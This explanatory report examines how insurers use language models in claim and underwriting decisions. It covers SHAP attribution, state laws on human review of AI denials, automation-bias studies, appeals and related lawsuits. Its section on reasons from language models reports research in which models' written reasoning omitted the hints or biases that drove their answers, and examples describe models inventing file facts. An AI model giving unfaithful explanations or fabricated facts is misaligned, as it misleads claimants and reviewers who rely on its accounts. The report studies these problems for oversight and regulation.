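An insurer can calculate reasons for a predictive model's output with feature attribution, which divides a score or price among the inputs. EIOPA mentions two common tools. LIME changes the inputs slightly and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP uses a rule from game theory, in which

share of an input = average change in the prediction when that input is added, over all possible orders.

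Suppose a car insurer's model predicts $600 for a typical driver. It predicts $720 if the driver has a recent claim, $660 if the driver has a high mileage, and $840 for a driver with both. The shares of the extra $240 depend on which factor comes first, so SHAP averages the two orders:

| Order | Due to recent claim | Due to high mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Recent claim added first | $120 | $120 |
| High mileage added first | $180 | $60 |
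| **Average** | **$150** | **$90** |

The insurer can then tell the driver that the recent claim was the main reason for the higher price. The shares depend on assumptions, such as what counts as a typical driver, and EIOPA wants insurers to document those assumptions.

Feature attribution does not check whether a model's inputs are true. If a language model had invented the driver's recent claim, SHAP would still attribute $150 of the premium to it. The insurer would then be giving the driver a false reason for the higher price, even though SHAP had correctly described how the pricing model calculated it.

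### Reasons from a language model

When an adjuster asks a language model why it proposed a denial, the model generates the answer like any other text, and nothing ensures that the answer matches the computation that produced the proposal. Reasons the model writes after the decision can't have influenced it, while reasoning it writes beforehand can, but may leave out the deciding factor.

Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning included the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average, so a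 longer explanation is no sign of a more faithful one. An adjuster's note in a claim file, such as "probably another slow leak", could act as a hint of this kind.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions without hints, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and argued for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. In some of these pairs, the model changed a fact to fit its answer.

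The two tests measure different things, so the same Claude model could do badly on one and almost perfectly on the other without contradiction. A model can give consistent answers to paired questions and still fail to mention a hint that influenced its answer. Neither percentage is an estimate of the share of insurance rationales that are unfaithful.

Hiring resembles underwriting in that both involve decisions about people. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had models screen job applicants whose names suggested different races and genders. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or gender had played any part, so an insurer that read only such reasoning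 would miss this kind of bias.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed one piece of information in a question, measured how much the model's answer changed, and compared this with what the model's explanation presented as important. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. In Tan and colleagues' photograph test, GPT-5.1 used stock phrases that fit almost any picture, so they can't explain the verdict on a particular one.

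These models are all old now, and none of the experiments used insurance files, so the rates for current claims tools are unknown. But Matton and colleagues' method would be easy to copy. An insurer could change "21 days" to "not stated" in the kitchen file and rerun the decision step several times. If the model still proposed a denial most of the time, the duration was probably not the main reason. The test would also show how different data would have changed the outcome, which the CJEU thought might be enough to explain a credit profile.

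### A false reason that satisfies the duty

A faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what drove the decision, can still rest on a false fact. In the kitchen claim, the invented duration triggered the exclusion, so the letter citing it would pass every test of faithfulness above. A model can also cite a true fact that did not decide the outcome, such as a late payment when the deciding factor was the applicant's name. This kind of explanation is much harder to contest, because an applicant who checks the late payment will find it correct.

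The kitchen letter also looks fully compliant, because it names the exclusion, states a fact, cites a document and applies the policy to the fact. An examiner who reads only letters would be more likely to criticize a vague but honest one, such as "we are not satisfied that the leak was sudden".

Under the model act's wording, the letter fails because its explanation is not accurate. California's statute is less clear, because an insurer could argue that it reasonably explained the basis it relied on, even though that basis was wrong. The homeowner's better argument is that the statute separately forbids misrepresenting pertinent facts to claimants. A violation must be knowing or frequent enough to indicate a general business practice, but California's regulations count constructive knowledge, meaning what the insurer should have known. That could apply here because the plumber's one-page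 report was in the insurer's own file.

The regulations also limit the required reasons to those "then within the insurer's knowledge". This phrase may help the homeowner more than the insurer, because an insurer can't know that a leak lasted three weeks if no evidence shows it. An insurer would presumably read the phrase as protection against having to give reasons it discovers later.

Another California rule bars insurers from denying a claim because of something said in a phone call or interview unless the file documents the conversation. If a model invents a remark by the claimant, a proper record of the call would expose it. The rule predates language models, and regulators could extend it to require support in the file for every factual reason in a denial. A machine-written summary should not count as documentation, since the invented remark may appear there too.

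In Europe, the GDPR has the clearest requirement that explanations be true: they must describe the process actually applied. People have a right to this explanation only if the decision was automated, but they can see their personal data and have inaccuracies corrected whether or not it was. For the woman with the invented back injury, the right to see and correct her data is probably more useful, because an employee made the reduced offer.

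### Seeing enough of the file

A customer can contest a false reason only by comparing it with the evidence. The homeowner can do this fairly easily, because the letter names the plumber's report and the plumber can supply a copy. A claimant whose insurer relied on a sixty-page medical record may have to read all of it to confirm that nothing there supports the stated reason.

In California, insurers handling property claims must give customers copies of documents about the evaluation of damage, such as estimates and reports, within 15 calendar days of a request. After the 2025 wildfires, survivors told the state's insurance commissioner that some adjusters' estimates were missing from the copies they received. Lara (2025) responded in *Insurer Duty to Provide Claim-Related Documents to Claimants Upon Request* that the duty covers preliminary documents as well as final ones.

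The insurer should therefore disclose a repair estimate drafted by a model. It is less clear whether it should disclose a summary of how long a leak lasted, since that concerns whether the policy covers the loss, not what the repairs cost. Documents that "indicate fraud" are exempt, so if a model invents a discrepancy and writes a note suggesting fraud, the invented discrepancy may give the insurer grounds to withhold the note.

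Members of employer health plans in the United States have wider access. Boston University's *Notice of Claim Decision*, for example, offers free copies of any internal rule or guideline the plan relied on to deny a claim. Federal rules for such plans also let members see documents generated while the plan was making its decision, even if nobody relied on them. On its face, that includes a model's summary, which a patient could compare with the medical record.

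Under the GDPR, individuals can ask for the personal data a company holds about them, including data the company generated itself. An injury that a model wrongly attributes to a claimant is personal data, so the insurer should disclose it, normally within a month. The right covers the data but not necessarily every document in the file, and national law may restrict it, for example to protect a fraud investigation.

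Regulators can see much more than customers can. Section 2695.3 of the California Code of Regulations requires insurers to keep claim files for the current year and the previous four, and to open them to the commissioner's examiners. Customers, unlike examiners, remember the event, but they may have only the insurer's letter. Insurers could close much of this gap at almost no cost by quoting the supporting passage from the file in the letter, with its page number.

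Even that would not help the owner of the furniture workshop with the invented sprinklers, because an insurer that accepts an application has no adverse decision to explain.

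## Human review, appeals and lawsuits

Probably only someone at the insurer could catch the invented sprinklers before a fire. Lawmakers increasingly rely on such people. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts more than a dozen US states with rules for AI in decisions about health cover, and most of these rules put a person in charge of denials. The rules usually specify who that person must be, but they are much less clear about whether the person must open the original documents or can work from a machine-written summary.

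### California, Arizona and Texas

The state laws mainly cover utilisation review, in which a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. *California SB 1120* (2024) bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can do so. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, "as applicable", their clinical history.

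This comes close to requiring the reviewer to open the medical record, but the reviewer could instead read a summary of the patient's history. Suppose a patient needs a back operation, and the insurer's language model writes in its summary that she refused physiotherapy in March, although her record does not mention this. A doctor who reads the summary and denies the operation has arguably considered her clinical history. Another provision requires AI tools to base their determinations on the patient's own history and records, but an insurer could argue that a summary is not a determination.

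A less prominent rule may do more to expose the error. When the insurer tells the treating doctor about a denial, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor probably knows whether the patient refused physiotherapy and can call to correct the mistake. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the rule on who must decide but omits the list of what that person must consider.

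The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review" each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source. An earlier version would have banned AI from denying claims, but the final law does not mention AI.

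Arizona's wording works better against software that proposes denials than against software that summarises files. The sentence about physiotherapy is not a recommendation, so a medical director could believe it, exercise independent judgment and still reach the wrong result. Arizona has also dropped a requirement for the director to sign written denials of prior authorisation, although insurers must still record who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*.

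Texas instead restricts the software. SB 815, passed in 2025, bars companies that carry out utilisation review from using an automated decision system to make a denial, "wholly or partly". The insurance commissioner can inspect their use of such systems at any time. The act leaves the reviewer's role to older Texas law, under which a physician directs utilisation review, and adds no rules on which documents anyone must read.

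SB 815 also exempts "administrative support", and an insurer could argue that summarising a record qualifies. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred systems that "assist in making" a denial, which would have made a summary tool much harder to defend.

### State laws passed in 2026

Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists new laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Three take effect in January 2027, and the Illinois law takes effect a year later. Most allow AI to help with a review but not to be the only basis for a denial.

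The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) copies much of California's wording on what the reviewer must consider. Its definition of AI includes systems that generate content "based on a foundation model", so it clearly covers language models.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) bars insurers from denying treatment as medically unnecessary solely on an AI system's output. A competent clinician or other regulated professional must review and approve the denial. The law also requires a review of the plan's terms of coverage. A similar rule for home insurance might have saved the kitchen claim, since the software had missed the endorsement that covered hidden pipes.

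Indiana has the clearest requirement that someone review a patient's medical record, but it covers only downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the provider billed. According to *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (Dankwa, 2026), AI cannot be the sole basis for downcoding a claim on medical necessity unless an employee or contractor has first reviewed the record. RISE describes the reviewer as a health care professional, which would be a stricter test. Under either description, an insurer could argue that the rule doesn't apply when AI is only part of the basis for its decision.

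| Law | Who reviews | What they must review | Must they open the original record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Physician or other competent licensed professional | Provider's recommendation, individual circumstances, clinical history "as applicable" | Not expressly |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurer's medical director | Each denial, individually | Not expressly |
| Texas SB 815 | Left to older law | Left to older law | Not expressly |
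| Washington SB 5395 | Physician or other licensed professional | Much the same as in California | Not expressly |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | Competent clinician or other regulated professional | The denial; the law also calls for a review of plan terms | Not expressly |
| Indiana HB 1271 | Employee or contractor | The patient's medical record | Yes, for some downcoding |

Several bills would go further. Dankwa describes two Pennsylvania bills that would require a healthcare provider to review the patient's clinical records before any determination and to document the assessment. A Louisiana bill would require a physician to review all medical records and sign each denial. Oklahoma's bill would require much less, since the human reviewer could simply accept the AI's output. RISE lists the Pennsylvania and Oklahoma bills as still pending in mid-2026, and the outcome of Louisiana's is unclear.

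Many patients would fall outside even a strict state law. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that most workers with employer health coverage are in plans that the employer funds itself, which a federal law, ERISA, generally exempts from state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run health plans for older and disabled people, has federal rules instead. Its insurers may not judge medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review denials based on medical necessity.

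KFF also notes that state laws on utilisation review do not necessarily cover refusals on other grounds, such as an exclusion in the plan. None of these laws applies to car or home insurance claims.

### Connecticut's rules for state employees

On 16 September 2026, Connecticut announced rules for AI in the health plans it provides for public employees. The rules cover the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan, which have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*). Comptroller Sean Scanlon wants legislators to enact similar rules for all state-regulated health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

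A state that pays for a health plan can demand more from the companies running it than a regulator can easily demand from the whole market. For example, it could ask for a log of every record that reviewers opened. It is unclear whether Connecticut's rules ask for such a log, or whether they specify who must review a denial and what that person must read.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers should be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, spot unexpected performance, interpret its output, and override it or stop the system. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For life and health underwriting, these duties start in December 2027.

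The article is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Overseers should be able to "remain aware" of it. But an underwriter who is aware of the bias may still have only a summary to read, and the article does not expressly require anyone to open the applicant's medical file. It does require two people to verify a match separately for some biometric identification systems, so its drafters could have specified checks for other systems too.

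### How often reviewers notice errors

No published experiment seems to have measured how often claims adjusters notice fabricated statements. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers in several studies deliberately gave professionals wrong advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, which radiologists grade on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram had a suggested grade that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

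| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Experience clearly helped, but the result is discouraging for laws that rely on professional qualifications. Grading a mammogram takes judgment, whereas an adjuster can determine how long the leak lasted by reading one page. But the adjuster may never open that page, while the radiologists had the mammogram in front of them.

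Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem either. In a 2025 randomised trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases with advice from GPT-4o available. The researchers inserted serious errors into one group's advice, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. About 70% of the participants consulted the model. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes use of the model as voluntary, as it often is in an office.

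*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a more hopeful result. In 50 notes drafted by a language model, an audit found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that note removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The 83% detection rate means very little because it is based on a single fabrication. A note about one emergency visit is also much easier to check than a sixty-page claim file.

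*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. It adds that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An insurer that shows its adjusters a fluent explanation beside each AI summary could therefore make them more likely to accept errors.

Reviewers also have trouble with information missing from summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts, and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. This may partly reflect which errors they noticed, since a single altered word is easy to miss. For example, one summary changed the description of a patient's narrowed heart valve from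 "moderate" to "severe".

### How many errors get through

The number of fabrications that survive review is

missed = files × share with a fabrication × (1 − share caught).

If 1% of 100,000 files contain a fabrication and reviewers catch 60% of them, they find 600 and miss 400. The share caught depends on how often reviewers open the source and how often they then recognise the error. For example, they would catch 60% by opening the source for 75% of files and recognising 80% of the fabrications there. The table assumes that reviewers catch no fabrications without opening the source.

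| Sources opened | Fabrications recognised in them | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 600 | 400 |
| 75% | 100% | 750 | 250 |
| 100% | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 920 |

More skilled reviewers would do an insurer almost no good if they rarely opened the source records. If they opened the records for only 10% of files, even perfect reviewers would miss 900 of the 1,000 fabrications. Requiring reviewers to be licensed physicians therefore does little good unless they also look at the records.

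If opening each file adds ten minutes to a review, 100,000 files would take about 16,700 extra hours, or roughly nine full-time employees for a year. Much of the saving from a summary tool comes from avoiding this reading, so insurers have a reason to keep reviews short. A faster compromise would be to check only the facts that decide the outcome of each denial, such as the leak's duration or the refused physiotherapy.

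### Appeals

An appeal can catch some of what the first reviewer missed, because the patient knows things the insurer's staff don't, and the treating doctor can send in the page of the medical record that contradicts the summary. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover a treatment can usually ask the insurer to reconsider. Under the Affordable Care Act, people with private insurance can then take many disputes to an independent external reviewer.

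Few people appeal when an insurer denies coverage. Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 4 million requests for prior authorisation in whole or in part in 2024, according to federal data. Patients and doctors appealed roughly one in nine of these denials, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. On HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual cover, customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims in 2023, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials they reconsidered.

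The 80% covers only denials that were appealed, and it may differ from the share of all denials that are wrong because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. A reversal can also result from new documents, so it doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. Out of 1,000 denials, about 110 would lead to an appeal, of which 88 would succeed and 22 would fail. Nobody would look again at the other 890, so even if every appeal were decided correctly, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 88 to 978.

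Suppose all 400 fabrications that got past the reviewers led to denials, and patients appealed at the Medicare Advantage rate. There would be about 44 appeals and 36 reversals, which would leave 364 people with a decision based on a false statement. At the marketplace rate, there would be fewer than four appeals. An obviously false reason might lead more people to appeal, but only if the letter states it.

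If the second reviewer in an appeal reads the same summary, they may also miss the invented physiotherapy refusal. Dankwa notes that Louisiana's bill would have barred AI from later reviews when a patient appealed because of its use. This would have reduced the risk. KFF describes how patients and doctors can now use AI to write appeal letters. This may increase the number of appeals, though a letter with invented facts could damage a good case.

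Some errors give customers no reason to appeal. The workshop owner with the invented sprinklers got cover, and the driver of the silver car received $250 she was not owed. People with car or home claims can complain to the state insurance department or sue, but they generally have no equivalent of the health insurance appeal system.

States are starting to collect more figures on denials. Maryland's new law requires quarterly reports of adverse decisions and lets the commissioner investigate large increases, and Washington's provides for annual reports on AI-aided denials, according to RISE. A sudden jump in denials could reveal a bad change to a model's prompt. To find fabrications, insurers would also need to record why they reversed each denial, with a separate category for denials that relied on statements the file did not support.

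### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The best-known lawsuits over automated denials concern older kinds of software, and nobody has shown that the disputed tools are foundation models. The lawsuits still help show how courts treat human review that may be only nominal.

In November 2023, families of Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth in Minnesota. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) recounts their allegation that the companies used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care in breach of members' insurance agreements. According to the complaint, the program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. The plaintiffs also allege a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. This figure has the same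 weakness as the 80% figure above.

UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff plan a patient's care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) also describes it as a tool that care coordinators use. In the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025), the company reserved its arguments that the federal Medicare Act overrides the claims, that the plaintiffs had not completed the required appeals, and that they had sued the wrong party.

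In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two based on the insurance contract proceed. Those two claims concern UnitedHealthcare's promise to members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's Payer Issues. In September 2025 the court refused to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases.

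The plaintiffs won a larger victory in March 2026, when the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the technology was designed to override doctors' clinical judgment, as Albarazi (2026) reported in *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, took the order as a sign that such lawsuits are gaining traction. The order does not decide whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong.

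The court has not yet decided whether the case can cover a whole class of members. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit their experts' evidence on that question. The court's earlier *Scheduling Order* (2025) had work with trial experts running until April 2027, but that date may have changed.

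The plaintiffs want damages that include part of the premiums they paid. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company had known for months about their theory that premiums should count towards damages.

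### The Cigna and Humana cases

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, concerns PxDx, a program that compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considers appropriate for it. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors then denied mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Their complaint draws on ProPublica's reporting that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

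Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology rather than AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that PxDx runs after treatment, so no patient goes without care. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let others continue. The judge found it plausible that Cigna had not followed plan terms under which a medical director decides what is medically necessary.

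*Barrows v. Humana*, filed in Kentucky in December 2023, makes similar allegations to *Lokken* about the same tool, nH Predict. Humana has said that it keeps a "human in the loop" and that doctors' judgment and Medicare's rules determine coverage. It also argued that the plaintiffs should have completed the Medicare appeals process before suing. In 2025 the court let part of the case go ahead. In May 2026, KFF described such lawsuits as still moving through the courts, and it is unclear how far the Cigna and Humana cases have progressed since.

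If the 1.2-second average is right, the doctors could not have read those files, however qualified they were. An insurer's logs can be strong evidence that a review was nominal. But review time alone would not show that a doctor had only nominally reviewed a language model's work. A doctor could spend ten minutes reading a model's summary that includes an invented refusal of physiotherapy, never check it against the medical records, and still look diligent in the log, unless it also records which documents the doctor opened.

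An insurer that promises decisions by physicians could face a similar contract claim if its physicians only approve what a language model has written. The claim would be harder to win if the physicians read the model's summary carefully and made up their own minds, because the insurer would then have kept its promise, at least as worded.

### Fabricated output in court

No lawsuit or enforcement action over a fabrication by an insurer's language model seems to have become public. In the closest enforcement case KFF describes, the US Labor Department accused a large administrator of employer health plans of denying claims in bulk without assessing each one. The administrator agreed to a settlement that created a fund to compensate patients. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI and concerned missing reviews rather than invented facts.

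Damien Charlotin's public database listed 2,292 court cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect content by November 2026, according to *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious.

This contrast probably reflects who checks the output more than how often the models invent things. A lawyer's opponent has a strong reason to look up each citation and can do so in minutes because court decisions are public. A claim file is private, and the customer may see only the letter. An insurer that discovers an invented fact can also correct the decision and pay without anyone outside the company learning of the error. The lack of insurance cases is therefore weak evidence that insurers' models rarely invent facts.

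Courts have also begun to add source checks to their rules. In September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit proposed that a person verify the cited authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Under a comparable rule for insurers, the adjuster in the kitchen claim would have had to confirm that the three-week figure was in the plumber's report before sending the letter.
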